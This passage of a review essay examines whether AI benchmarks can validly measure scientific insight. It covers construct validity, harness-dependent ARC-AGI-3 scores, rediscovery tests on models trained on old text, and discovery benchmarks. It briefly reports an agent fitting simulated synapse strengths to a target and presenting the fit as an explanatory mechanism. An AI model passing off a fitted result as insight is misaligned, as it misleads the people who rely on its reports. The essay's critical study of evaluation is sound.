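Cronbach and Meehl show how to estimate how much of the variation in a test's scores is irrelevant to what the test is meant to measure. If designers define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the reliable variation in creativity scores (0.40² = 0.16) is irrelevant to creativity. By the same calculation, about 12% of the variation in the rediscovery score would be irrelevant to insight in Pattern A (0.35²), and about 66% in Pattern B (0.81²).

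An advocate could object that insight is not independent of knowledge, since nobody can replace the framework of physics without knowing physics. This is a good objection. Messick himself says that what counts as irrelevant is contentious, and that skill in communicating mathematics may be irrelevant to mathematical knowledge but part of a broader mathematical competence. If the advocate takes this line, though, the two insight tests must still have something in common once general ability has been taken out. Let *r* be the correlation between the two tests, and let *g* be the correlation of each test with an index of general ability. The correlation that remains is:

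(*r* − *g*²) / (1 − *g*²)

If *r* is 0.80 and *g* is 0.88, the remainder is only 0.11, and a cheaper general benchmark would rank the models almost as well. If *r* is still 0.80 but *g* is 0.60, the remainder is 0.69, which would be good evidence that the two tests measure something in common besides general ability.

### Whether benchmarks separate one ability from another

Concern about general ability first became prominent with safety benchmarks. In 2024 Ren and colleagues found that many of them ranked models much as a general capability score did, so developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety, a practice that became known as "safetywashing". In a much broader later study, Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight benchmarks whose results were too uniform or too sensitive to formatting, and grouped the rest by the concept each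 was meant to measure.

For capability benchmarks, the results look like Pattern B. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks often agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as closely as rankings on benchmarks for the same concept agreed with each other. The researchers also tried to predict individual answers that they had held back, first using one underlying ability for each pair of benchmarks and then a separate ability for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate abilities improved the predictions by only 0.011 for pairs that combined reasoning with knowledge and by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, so reasoning and knowledge were no easier to tell apart than two tests of reasoning.

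The results also showed signs of Pattern C. Benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to agree, and format predicted agreement better than the intended concept did. The effect was strongest for free-form answers graded by a language model. Validating one open-ended breakthrough test against another is therefore risky, since the two might agree only because a language model grades both.

A benchmark can measure something other than what its name suggests. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a passage about a man and a woman who go to the gym together, followed by a question about which of them is strong. The passage gives no way of knowing. A biased model might pick the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Designers of a breakthrough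 test could check whether its scores also correlate more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other breakthrough tests.

The study also contains an encouraging result for those designers. Models that did well on refusal benchmarks, which reward declining harmful requests, tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which penalise declining harmless ones. Treating these as separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062, more than for any other pair of concepts. People devised over-refusal tests to catch a specific failure that the earlier tests missed. Designers could build a breakthrough test on a similar idea, using problems that well-informed models fail because they rely on the accepted theory.

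These results don't prove that insight is inseparable from general ability, since none of the benchmarks tested insight. The study also included only tasks that a model answers in a single turn. The open models it tested ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a range wide enough to make most abilities rise together. Vocabulary and height would correlate strongly among children aged five to fifteen for the same reason. Correlations among a few leading models might be much weaker. Still, the study is a good reason to treat general ability as the default explanation of a new score until the test's designers rule it out.

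### One model with two scores

The method can also change a single model's score. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which a model explores unfamiliar turn-based games and has to work out their rules and goals without instructions. During a test, a model runs inside a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

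With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used features OpenAI designed for Astra. This harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so Astra could build on earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
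|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap between them. At low effort, switching harnesses changed the score by about 80 percentage points. If a regulator had set a cut score of 80%, Astra would have exceeded it with only one of the two harnesses.

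Both figures are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its developer's own tools. OpenAI had already argued for the second approach in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored so poorly with the official harness. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its point that scores from the official harness can understate a model's ability. The score from the better harness is more relevant to a judgement about danger, because someone who wanted to misuse a model would not choose a worse harness.

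Comparing scores across the two conditions is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison, with both models on the Standard harness, is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

The higher score also comes with less evidence about the response process. With the Standard harness, examiners could read the notes in which Astra recorded objects, rules and plans in its own compact notation. The Provider Adapter preserved reasoning that ARC Prize could not see. In a breakthrough test, the harness that brought out a model's best performance could therefore also make it hardest to check where an idea came from.

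### How well AI evaluation meets these standards

Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, selected 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models, and had 29 experts review them. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested, which leaves about 41% of all the papers with a widely accepted definition (0.782 × 0.522 ≈ 0.41). About 35% compared their results with another benchmark for a similar ability, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

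The review covers papers up to 2024, and reviewers assessing the same paper agreed only moderately. A missing validity argument doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid. But if many benchmarks for familiar abilities lack an agreed definition, it would be surprising if tests of insight did better. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the validity of many popular psychological tests for humans is also unknown, because few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice on measuring it.

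Salaudeen and colleagues describe how evaluators can use imperfect tests. Evaluators first decide whether a claim concerns a criterion or a construct, then state the claim exactly, and finally ask whether their measurements support it. Success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems may be reasonable evidence that a model can answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but it is much weaker evidence that the model reasons about mathematics like a human expert. A poor measure of a broad construct can still support a narrower claim, so a rediscovery test that failed to establish insight might still show that a model can derive a particular theory from particular sources.

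A more ambitious approach is to predict how models will perform on tasks they have not yet attempted. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which appeared in *Nature* in 2026, describes 18 scales for rating what a task demands. A language model rates each question on each scale. Researchers use these ratings and the tested model's results to estimate its level on each ability, and they also use the ratings to predict whether it will succeed on a new question. The predictions work well even for tasks and benchmarks that the researchers did not use to develop them. The second premise concerns performance outside the test, so supporting it requires this kind of prediction.

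*Scales++* (2025), a later study that uses the system, lists 16 scales, none of them for insight. The closest is probably the one for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction. An advocate could add an insight scale and test whether it improves predictions beyond those from reasoning, knowledge and abstraction. If it did, that would be better evidence than any single high score that insight is a separate construct. People can say how much insight a solved problem required, but open problems would be hard to rate because nobody yet knows whether they need a new framework or just a longer calculation.

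## Rediscovering past breakthroughs and predicting later ones

A test of insight is easiest to grade when the examiners know the answer and the system does not, as in rediscovery and prediction tests. But the examiners have to keep the answer out of the training data, the questions and the marking, which is hard to do.

### The Einstein Test

Benrimoh and colleagues designed the Einstein Test for an approach to building AI rather than for a finished model. Any model trained on the modern internet has read about relativity, so developers have to train a new system on old material. The 2025 proposal has six steps:

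1. The developers describe their system and how they will train it, and a committee checks the plan for bias.
2. The committee reveals which breakthrough it has chosen. The system should work without any tuning for that case.
3. The committee supplies a dataset of everything available before the breakthrough, possibly with simulated sensory experience, and checks that nothing later has slipped in.
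4. The developers train the system on this dataset, and the committee checks that the training does not nudge it towards the solution.
5. Historians of science help to write questions based on what motivated the original discoverers before they knew what they would find.
6. A separate team answers the system's requests for experimental results.

In the sixth step, the system can ask for experimental results as well as read. The team supplies a result if people at the time could have run the experiment. The system may also invent new apparatus and ask what it would show, but the team can refuse an experiment that costs far more than the original discovery did. A May 2026 revision condenses the procedure to four steps and makes the team responsible for getting newly designed experiments done.

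The run ends when the system claims to have an answer or gives up. Benrimoh and colleagues want the system to be able to give up, and they don't want the questions to suggest that an answer exists, since Einstein couldn't be sure there was one.

They say a pass would "strongly indicate the possibility" of superintelligence, because the system would have matched some of the greatest human achievements. The 2026 revision more cautiously treats success on past breakthroughs as a possible signal of future ones, and leaves open how many challenges a system must complete. Benrimoh and colleagues don't think a failure would rule out superintelligence, but they expect that at least some systems on the way to superintelligence would pass, because people develop expertise from far less text than current AI systems use. A failure would therefore be somewhat discouraging for the approach.

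The test would give a regulator only indirect evidence about a particular model. The tested system would share that model's design and training method but would have learned from different and much scarcer data. If it passed, people could reasonably expect the modern version to be at least as capable, but nobody would have tested that version for insight.

Old breakthroughs have an advantage over open problems because examiners already have the measurements to check a system's predictions. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) distinguishes between explaining a known result and predicting a new one. General relativity explained a drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds per century that astronomers had known about for decades. It also predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by twice the Newtonian estimate, which astronomers checked during the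 eclipse of 1919. A system trained on text from before 1911 could adjust a theory to fit Mercury's orbit, but it would not have the eclipse measurements. Examiners could use them to check the system's prediction immediately, though Einstein's contemporaries had to wait years to test his. Benrimoh and colleagues suggest a similar measure of how close a system has come, based on predicting a physical quantity such as an orbit.

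### Whether the model's knowledge stops in 1900 or 1911

*The Singularity Gate* quotes two versions of this test proposed by Hassabis. In July 2025 he suggested giving a system everything written up to 1900 and seeing whether it could come up with special and general relativity. In February 2026 he moved the cutoff to 1911 and asked only for general relativity. He added that "today's systems couldn't do that", which was a judgement rather than a test result.

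The choice between the 1900 and 1911 cutoffs matters a great deal because Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and the equivalence principle in 1907. Zahavy regards the equivalence principle as the leap that language models cannot make, but a model with a 1911 cutoff could learn it from its training data. The model would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of space and time and find the right equations, which took Einstein until 1915, but on Zahavy's account much of that work was search and deduction. A pass would therefore be strong evidence against his claim with the 1900 cutoff but only weak evidence with the 1911 cutoff.

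### Models trained on old text

Several developers have started to build the models that such a test needs. Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1900. According to the model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla then trained it on physics texts and on observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. The last stage used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. This version scored 0.58 on a physics evaluation, and a later one performed better.

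A model can score 0.58 without having rediscovered any of quantum theory. The exercise requires the model to explain why its physics fails, so the model starts out knowing that it does. Physicists in 1900 did not know that, and Planck himself at first treated packets of energy as a mathematical device. The reward can also reveal the answer, because if a grader rewards answers that resemble quantum theory, a model can reach them by trial and error without having read any modern text.

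*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on text from the web. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor transcription and a different mix of subjects account for the rest of the gap.

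The twin would be a useful control in a rediscovery test. Suppose Talkie failed to arrive at Alan Turing's 1936 account of computation. If the twin, whose training data probably covers Turing machines, could not explain them, that would indicate that models of this size are too weak for the task. If the twin explained them easily, Talkie's failure would be better evidence that it lacked the insight.

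Levine and colleagues raise Hassabis's question about general relativity but do not report trying to answer it. Talkie could not provide a fair test, because its pre-1931 training text covers both of Einstein's theories of relativity. The researchers suggest later targets, including Turing's paper, Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopying.

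So far they have reported two simpler experiments. In one, they measured how surprising Talkie found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The measure is the number of bits per byte of text:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length in bytes

If the model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, for instance, the surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. Surprise rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The rise suggests that Talkie mostly lacks knowledge of later decades, but surprise is a poor measure of foresight because unfamiliar names and vocabulary would also raise it.

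In the other experiment, Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text some example programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. They counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. Every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, the model took a program that encoded messages by shifting each letter forward five places, and changed a plus sign to a minus to make a program that decoded them. This is a modest but real generalisation, because nobody in 1930 had seen a digital computer. But the scoring rule would be too generous for a test of insight, because a computer can check 100 short programs in seconds, while a physicist in 1905 with 100 competing theories would have had no quick way to find the right one.

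### Why a pass or a failure would be hard to interpret

Keeping later knowledge out of a model trained on old text is difficult. Levine and colleagues call such models "contamination-free by construction", but their earlier 7-billion-parameter Talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter version contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such knowledge can enter through misdated modern documents, or through introductions and footnotes that editors added to old books. Hla's standard 22-billion-token base model also "includes some post-1900 data", according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the model card for another version, for which Hla trained a separate base model without that data. The version that scored 0.58 started from a 22-billion-token base, apparently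 the standard one.

Later information in the training data is easy to notice when a model with a 1930 cutoff mentions the United Nations. A footnote about relativity in a reprinted physics textbook would be much harder to find, and could be enough to invalidate the test.

Some ways of improving these models also bring in modern knowledge. Conventional software makes many mistakes when it converts scans of old books to text. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, training on such text gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription tools are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts. Turning Talkie into a chatbot could also have let in modern knowledge, because the modern models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were involved. Sonnet judged Talkie's answers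 during training, and Opus took part in practice conversations with it.

Clean text is also scarce. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Earlier cutoffs leave less text. Hla's *GPT-1905*, whose cutoff falls just before special relativity, was trained on about 40 billion tokens. Models trained without access to the answer will therefore be much weaker than the best current models, which were all trained on text that contains it. A clean pass by a weak model would be remarkable, but a failure could mean either that the approach cannot produce insight or just that there was too little text to train the model properly.

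With AInstein, Mishra and colleagues avoid this difficulty by giving existing models landmark discoveries disguised as conceptual puzzles. A model can still recognise an idea without its name. For example, a model trained on thousands of explanations of relativity could probably recognise the theory in a puzzle about a signal whose speed is the same for every observer, even if the puzzle never mentions light. Success would show that the model can use the idea in unfamiliar terms, which is harder than reciting it but easier than discovering it. Examiners could learn more by adding puzzles based on an invented physics that appears in no book. If a model solved the disguised historical puzzles much more often than invented ones of similar difficulty, memory would be the more likely explanation.

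Researchers can also avoid leaked text by using no text. WAM's *NYU Abu Dhabi study shows AI can rediscover fundamental physics laws* (2026) describes how Aya Abdelhaq, Pellegrino Piantadosi and Fernando Quevedo applied relatively simple AI techniques to data on particles discovered in the 1950s and 1960s. The system found organising principles that had taken physicists decades to identify. This is a cleaner rediscovery than any a modern language model could make, but it weakens the case for treating rediscovery as a sign of superintelligence, because a simple technique can recover an important pattern once people have chosen the right data.

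The choice of question can give away part of the answer even when nothing has leaked. In the nineteenth century, astronomers knew of two planets that strayed from the paths Newton's theory predicted. They explained the irregularities of Uranus by an unseen planet, found Neptune in 1846, and kept Newton's theory. They tried the same explanation for Mercury but found no such planet, because Mercury's orbit required a new theory of gravity. A designer of an Einstein Test today would choose Mercury, and the system could then infer from the question that this anomaly requires a new theory, which astronomers at the time could not know. Including Uranus as well would test whether the system can tell when to keep the old theory.

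A task's wording can also give away part of the answer. The 2026 revision of the Einstein Test warns against drawing attention to clues whose importance became clear only in hindsight, but it still includes explaining time dilation as a sample task.

### The Singularity Gate

Testing models on recent findings avoids the shortage of old text, because examiners can use the strongest models available. Wolf suggested in 2025 that examiners might take a recent discovery that a model should not know about and see whether the model started to ask the right questions. *The Singularity Gate* also uses recent discoveries, but it supplies the questions and grades the answers. It is an unfinished draft with no named author. The discussion and the section on how its items were chosen are still notes marked "To draft", and an appendix for the judges' full instructions has only a placeholder.

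The benchmark has 104 findings from five fields, with the most (30) in the life sciences and the fewest (17) in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Each finding has to overturn or substantially revise a "prevailing default in its subfield", which is a much lower standard than replacing the framework of a field. For example, one finding is the disproof of the Berger-Coburn conjecture, a claim about a class of mathematical operators. The disproof surprised specialists but did not change how mathematicians pose their questions. Even a perfect score would therefore be only indirect evidence of paradigm-shifting insight.

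The draft's precautions against contamination are unusually thorough. The developers asked each model about well-known events, such as elections and sports finals, to find out when its knowledge ends. They accepted only findings that became public after the latest cutoff among the five models. They also searched for earlier traces in places that an ordinary web search misses, such as conference slides and press releases. They rejected one result about quantum algorithms because a preprint had appeared three months before the cutoff. The method still has a small gap. The developers describe the date found from popular events as a lower bound on the true cutoff, but they would need an upper bound to exclude contamination with certainty, because a model could have read some later papers without learning who won an election.

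The developers also removed hints from the questions. An early version of one item asked which "surprising counterexample" disproves the Berger-Coburn conjecture, and the final version asks whether the conjecture can be proved. But the selection of items still hints at the answers. The benchmark uses yes-or-no questions where a finding overturned a clear expectation, so a model that always contradicted the textbook view would get the direction right every time. As with Uranus and Mercury, adding questions for which the textbook view turned out to be right would fix this.

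Five models took the test at their highest reasoning settings, each in its developer's own harness, with tools but no web search. Other language models then judged the answers. For each item, a judge read the abstract of the published paper and all five answers, then gave each answer up to 5 points for reasoning (*R*) and up to 5 for outcome (*O*). Outcome means how well the answer matches the finding, and reasoning means how well the explanation anticipates the mechanism in the abstract. The score for an item is:

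score = 100% × (*R* × *O*) / 25

An answer with marks of 2 for reasoning and 3 for outcome scores 6 out of 25, or 24%. The marks are multiplied so that a lucky guess, with 5 for outcome and 0 for reasoning, scores nothing. The final score is the average over all items, which is usually higher than the score calculated from the average marks. If a model gets 4 and 4 on one item and 0 and 0 on another, its item scores are 64% and 0%, which average 32%. Multiplying its average marks, 2 and 2, would give only 16%.

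The table shows each model's average marks and its score with two panels of judges. The draft uses the two-judge scores as its main result.

| Model | Reasoning | Outcome | Two judges | Three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.17 | 1.66 | 17.75% | 20.60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.04 | 1.57 | 16.08% | 14.80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.95 | 1.53 | 15.11% | 16.54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.87 | 1.52 | 14.42% | 15.17% |
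| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.83 | 1.43 | 13.67% | 15.44% |

No model gave a fully correct answer to any item. The differences between the models are small compared with the uncertainty. The leader's margin over second place is 1.67 percentage points, about 0.8 times its standard error, so chance could easily account for it. The error bars in the draft's charts make the margins look more certain than they are because they show 50% confidence intervals instead of the usual 95%.

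### What the judges change

The developers rewrote the judges' instructions several times. Under the sixth version, judges gave credit for reasoning that was competent in general, but under the seventh they gave it only for reasoning that anticipated the mechanism in the published abstract. On a set of calibration answers, this change reduced Claude Opus 4.7's average reasoning mark from 4.60 to 2.70 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 4.18 to 2.18, while outcome marks barely moved. If an answer had an outcome mark of 3 and its reasoning mark fell from 4 to 2, its score would drop from 48% to 24%.

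A good argument for the stricter instructions is that a fluent explanation of the wrong mechanism should not count as foresight. But what a score of 20% means now depends on the version of the instructions, so anyone who set a cut score would have to tie it to one version. The stricter version also makes the two marks less independent, because both now compare the answer with the same abstract. A model that reasoned its way to a different mechanism, perhaps a correct one that nobody had published, would lose points on both.

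The choice of judges also affects the ranking. The original panel had one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, none of which was taking the test. After seeing the results, the developers removed the Google judge, Gemini 3 Flash, because it gave Claude models much higher marks than the others. GPT-5.5 was last with all three judges but is second with the remaining two. Of those two, OpenAI's judge ranked it first and Anthropic's ranked it last.

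The developers had a reason to suspect Gemini 3 Flash of bias. The average product of the two marks it gave was 5.39 for Claude answers and 3.61 for the rest, a much larger difference than the other two judges showed. But this is not necessarily bias, because Claude's answers may be better. Marks from human specialists on even a sample of items would help to settle which judge was right. GPT-5.5's answers seem fairly stable, as a second run on part of the benchmark scored within one or two percentage points of the first.

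The draft reports no human scores either. Without them, nobody can tell whether 17.75% is poor. Specialists who answered the same questions before publication might have scored 60% or 10%.

### Whether a discoverer must be able to predict discoveries

The draft's claim that failure "falsifies" a system's readiness to drive science rests on the assumption that a model that cannot predict other people's findings "cannot be expected to generate new ones". The history of physics contains clear counterexamples, such as Ernest Rutherford's discovery of the atomic nucleus. In 1909 Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden, who worked in his laboratory, fired alpha particles at thin metal foil and found that a few bounced back. The result astonished Rutherford, and two years later he explained it by proposing that atoms have a small, dense nucleus. If a test in 1908 had asked him to predict the result, he would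 almost certainly have answered wrongly.

To address this objection, the draft includes only findings whose central idea someone could in principle have derived from earlier knowledge. But the people who judged this already knew the findings, and hindsight makes discoveries look easier to derive than they were. No model fully derived any of the 104 findings, and the draft offers no evidence that a human could have. The Einstein Test is more realistic in this respect, because it lets a system request experiments and revise its ideas in light of the results.

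Scientists can also choose to work on the problem they understand best, but the benchmark requires a model to answer other people's questions in five fields and reach the same answers those people did. A scientist who transformed one field could do badly on the questions from nearly all the others.

A defender of the benchmark could retreat to the claim that failure is evidence against readiness without being proof. That is reasonable, but how strong the evidence is depends on how often a capable discoverer would fail. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being able to make major discoveries, that 60% of capable systems would fail the benchmark, and that 95% of incapable ones would. After a failure, the chance that the system is capable becomes:

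(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14

With these invented figures, failure lowers the chance of readiness from 20% to about 14%. Failure would rule out readiness only if no capable system could fail. It is also unclear what counts as a failure unless a passing score has been set.

A larger study, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), tests some of these abilities separately. Its benchmark, CUSP, draws on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. Six models had to judge whether an advance would happen, choose the method behind it from four options, propose a method of their own, and predict when the advance would become public.

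One advance concerned opioid painkillers. Researchers found that drugs acting on a particular step in a cell receptor's cycle could strengthen pain relief in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 rated the finding unlikely by December 2025, the month it appeared. When asked for a date, it predicted November 2029. When asked which of four methods was most promising, it rejected two for sensible reasons and chose a third as the most plausible, but the researchers had used the fourth.

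Overall, GPT-5.4 chose the right method for 79.2% of advances made after its training data ended, where guessing would give 25%. But no model scored above 52.6% at predicting whether an advance would happen, where guessing would give 50%. All six models tended to predict dates that were too late.

The marks for the models' own proposals bear most directly on *The Singularity Gate*. Graders gave the proposals average marks of 4.8 to 6.0 out of 10 for feasibility, but no model averaged more than 3.3 for agreement with the method that researchers used. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the novelty mark rose from 2.4 to 4.9, while agreement rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. Models can therefore become better at proposing new and workable ideas without becoming much better at guessing which idea someone else will publish, the only ability that *The Singularity Gate* gives credit for. The feasibility marks are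 opinions, since nobody ran the proposed experiments.

The study also gives some idea of how much contamination matters. GPT-5.4 chose the right method only slightly more often for advances from before its cutoff (83.0%) than for later ones, so models do not automatically absorb every finding published while their training data was being collected. Direct access to the answer mattered much more. When Wu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 search for material from before its cutoff, its score for predicting the dates of later advances rose by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Letting it search without that date limit raised the score by a further 0.44.

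One result suggests that people can forecast science better than some models. Human participants received the same background material as GPT-4o on 100 advances in AI. They were right about whether an advance would happen 73.0% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and chose the right method 67.0% of the time, compared with 40.0%. The comparison is limited because GPT-4o's knowledge ended in October 2023, and on the full benchmark it chose the right method far less often than GPT-5.4. Many of the advances had also already happened when the participants answered. Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognised, but some familiarity may have remained. Wu and colleagues studied individual advances and leave open whether the same limits on forecasting apply to changes of paradigm.

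It also does not show that good forecasters make discoveries. In *The Singularity Gate*, mathematics was the worst or nearly the worst field for all five models, with scores between 10.00% and 14.12%. Yet AI systems have produced some of their clearest original results in mathematics. This is only weak evidence that low scorers can make discoveries, because other models may have produced those results. A direct test would ask specialists to answer the benchmark's questions in their own field before the findings became public, then compare those who had made major discoveries with equally knowledgeable colleagues who had not. If the discoverers did much better, a low score would be meaningful evidence that a system lacked something discovery requires. If the two groups did about equally well, the benchmark would be measuring a different skill.

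## Open-ended discovery tests and discoveries made by AI

An open-ended test gives an AI system some data or a simulator and a question that nobody has fully answered, and examiners grade whatever it finds. No answer key can leak because none exists, but examiners must therefore judge each finding on its merits, which is hard even for specialists. When OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it said that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review".

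Two recent benchmarks use language models as judges. In mathematics, software can check a proof line by line, which is more reliable. AI systems have also produced hundreds of claimed solutions to open mathematical problems since the summer of 2026, so mathematics offers the most evidence about AI discoveries outside tests.

### Accurate predictions with little insight

Geng and colleagues worked with ten specialists to build EurekaBench, a set of 26 problems from six fields, most of them in neuroscience (10) and astrophysics (7). Each problem begins with an observation that challenged the specialists' understanding. In one, two models of turbulence in a fusion reactor match on how well the plasma holds its energy but differ by a factor of two on how much power the reactor produces. An agent has up to four hours to run experiments in a simulator. It then submits a written explanation of the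 mechanism, a program that makes predictions from it, and a log of what it tried.

The mechanism has to satisfy every domain constraint, meaning a basic assumption that people in the field accept. The program earns between 0 and 1 point on each prediction criterion, using data held back from the agent. Judges then answer yes-or-no insight questions, 306 in all, about what the mechanism can explain. On a problem about Antarctic ice shelves, for example, the questions cover why ice deforms differently under compression and under extension. If the mechanism satisfies all the constraints, its combined score is:

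score = (prediction points + insight points) / (prediction criteria + insight questions)

An agent that earned 3 points on 5 prediction criteria and answered 4 of 9 insight questions would score 7/14, or 50%. If its mechanism broke a single constraint, it would score 0.

Seven agents took the test. The last row of the table gives the scores for the best mechanisms human scientists have found so far.

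| Agent | Predictive accuracy | Insight | Problems with a broken constraint | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 | 29.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 of 26 | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 of 26 | 14.6% |
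| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 of 26 | 12.9% |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 | 63.7% |

The two best agents predicted almost as accurately as the human mechanisms but supported far fewer insights. Specialists who read some of the logs saw how this happened. On one neuroscience problem, an agent adjusted the strength of simulated synapses until the output matched the target, then presented the fitted result as the mechanism. On the fusion problem, Claude Fable 5.1 noted that one effect might be a numerical artefact but did not run the experiment that would have settled the question.

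The gap between agents and humans is probably smaller than the table suggests. The human mechanisms come from published research, which had no four-hour limit, and some of the insight questions come from the same research. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would get no credit for a different but equally good insight.

Other features of the test may make the agents look better than they are. The judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could run further experiments to see what followed from a mechanism. When Geng and colleagues removed the judges' access to the simulator, Claude Fable 5.1's insight score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%, so almost half of the insights credited to the agent depended on the judge's work. The specialists also found some of the automated verdicts too generous. The fusion specialist thought Fable's submission was the best he or she had reviewed, and compared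 it to a master's student's work. Both judges were also contestants, although neither scored well.

Geng and colleagues also showed Fable the insight questions in advance on two problems. This raised the contribution of insight to its combined score by 32.5 percentage points on one and 15.8 on the other. Wolf, who thinks the hard part of discovery is finding the question, could cite this result in his favour. But one would expect any test-taker to do better after seeing the questions in advance, and two problems are too few to tell the explanations apart.

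Even this kind of test can be contaminated. Geng and colleagues blocked the original papers from the agents' web searches, but the papers may have been in the models' training data.

### Novel claims without controls

*TruthInsightBench* gives an AI agent data and a neutral research goal and lets it decide what to claim. Its developers made 40 tasks from peer-reviewed studies in ten fields, after checking that they could re-derive at least two of each study's main results from the data alone. A language model judges the evidence for the agent's claims on 29 items under six headings, instead of comparing the claims with a fixed list of insights. A null result or a counterexample can score as highly as a positive finding.

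Four agents took the test, all running the same underlying model. Their total scores ranged from 58.4 to 60.3 out of 100, and the developers found no statistically reliable difference between any two of them. All four were strong and weak in the same places:

| Heading | Points available | Typical score |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that others can audit | 45 | 35–36 |
| Novelty | 10 | 8–9 |
| Control tests | 15 | About 2 |
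| Robustness to changes in the analysis | 15 | 1–2 |
| Support from other datasets | 10 | Close to 0 |
| Falsifiability | 5 | 1–2 |

(These scores add up to only about 50, so the totals cannot be a simple sum of them.)

An agent with this profile might find that two variables rise together, report it clearly with code that anyone can rerun, and never check whether a third variable explains both. The agents made plenty of claims, about four distinct ones each per task. Their high novelty scores are a reason for caution about using novelty to measure insight, because a claim can be new to the literature and still have almost no evidence to support it.

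All four agents used the same model, so the narrow range of scores may reflect that model more than AI systems in general. The developers leave repeated runs and tests of other models to later work, and they can't rule out that the model had read the original studies.

A low score is also weak evidence that a system lacks paradigm-shifting insight. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity contained no new data, control tests or second dataset, so it would have done badly under several of these headings. The benchmark defines a discovery as any testable claim that adds to what people know about the objects under study, which would include the findings of most ordinary papers. Both benchmarks are therefore useful tests of whether an agent can do sound research within a field, but an agent could do that very well without ever replacing a framework.

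### Proofs of open problems

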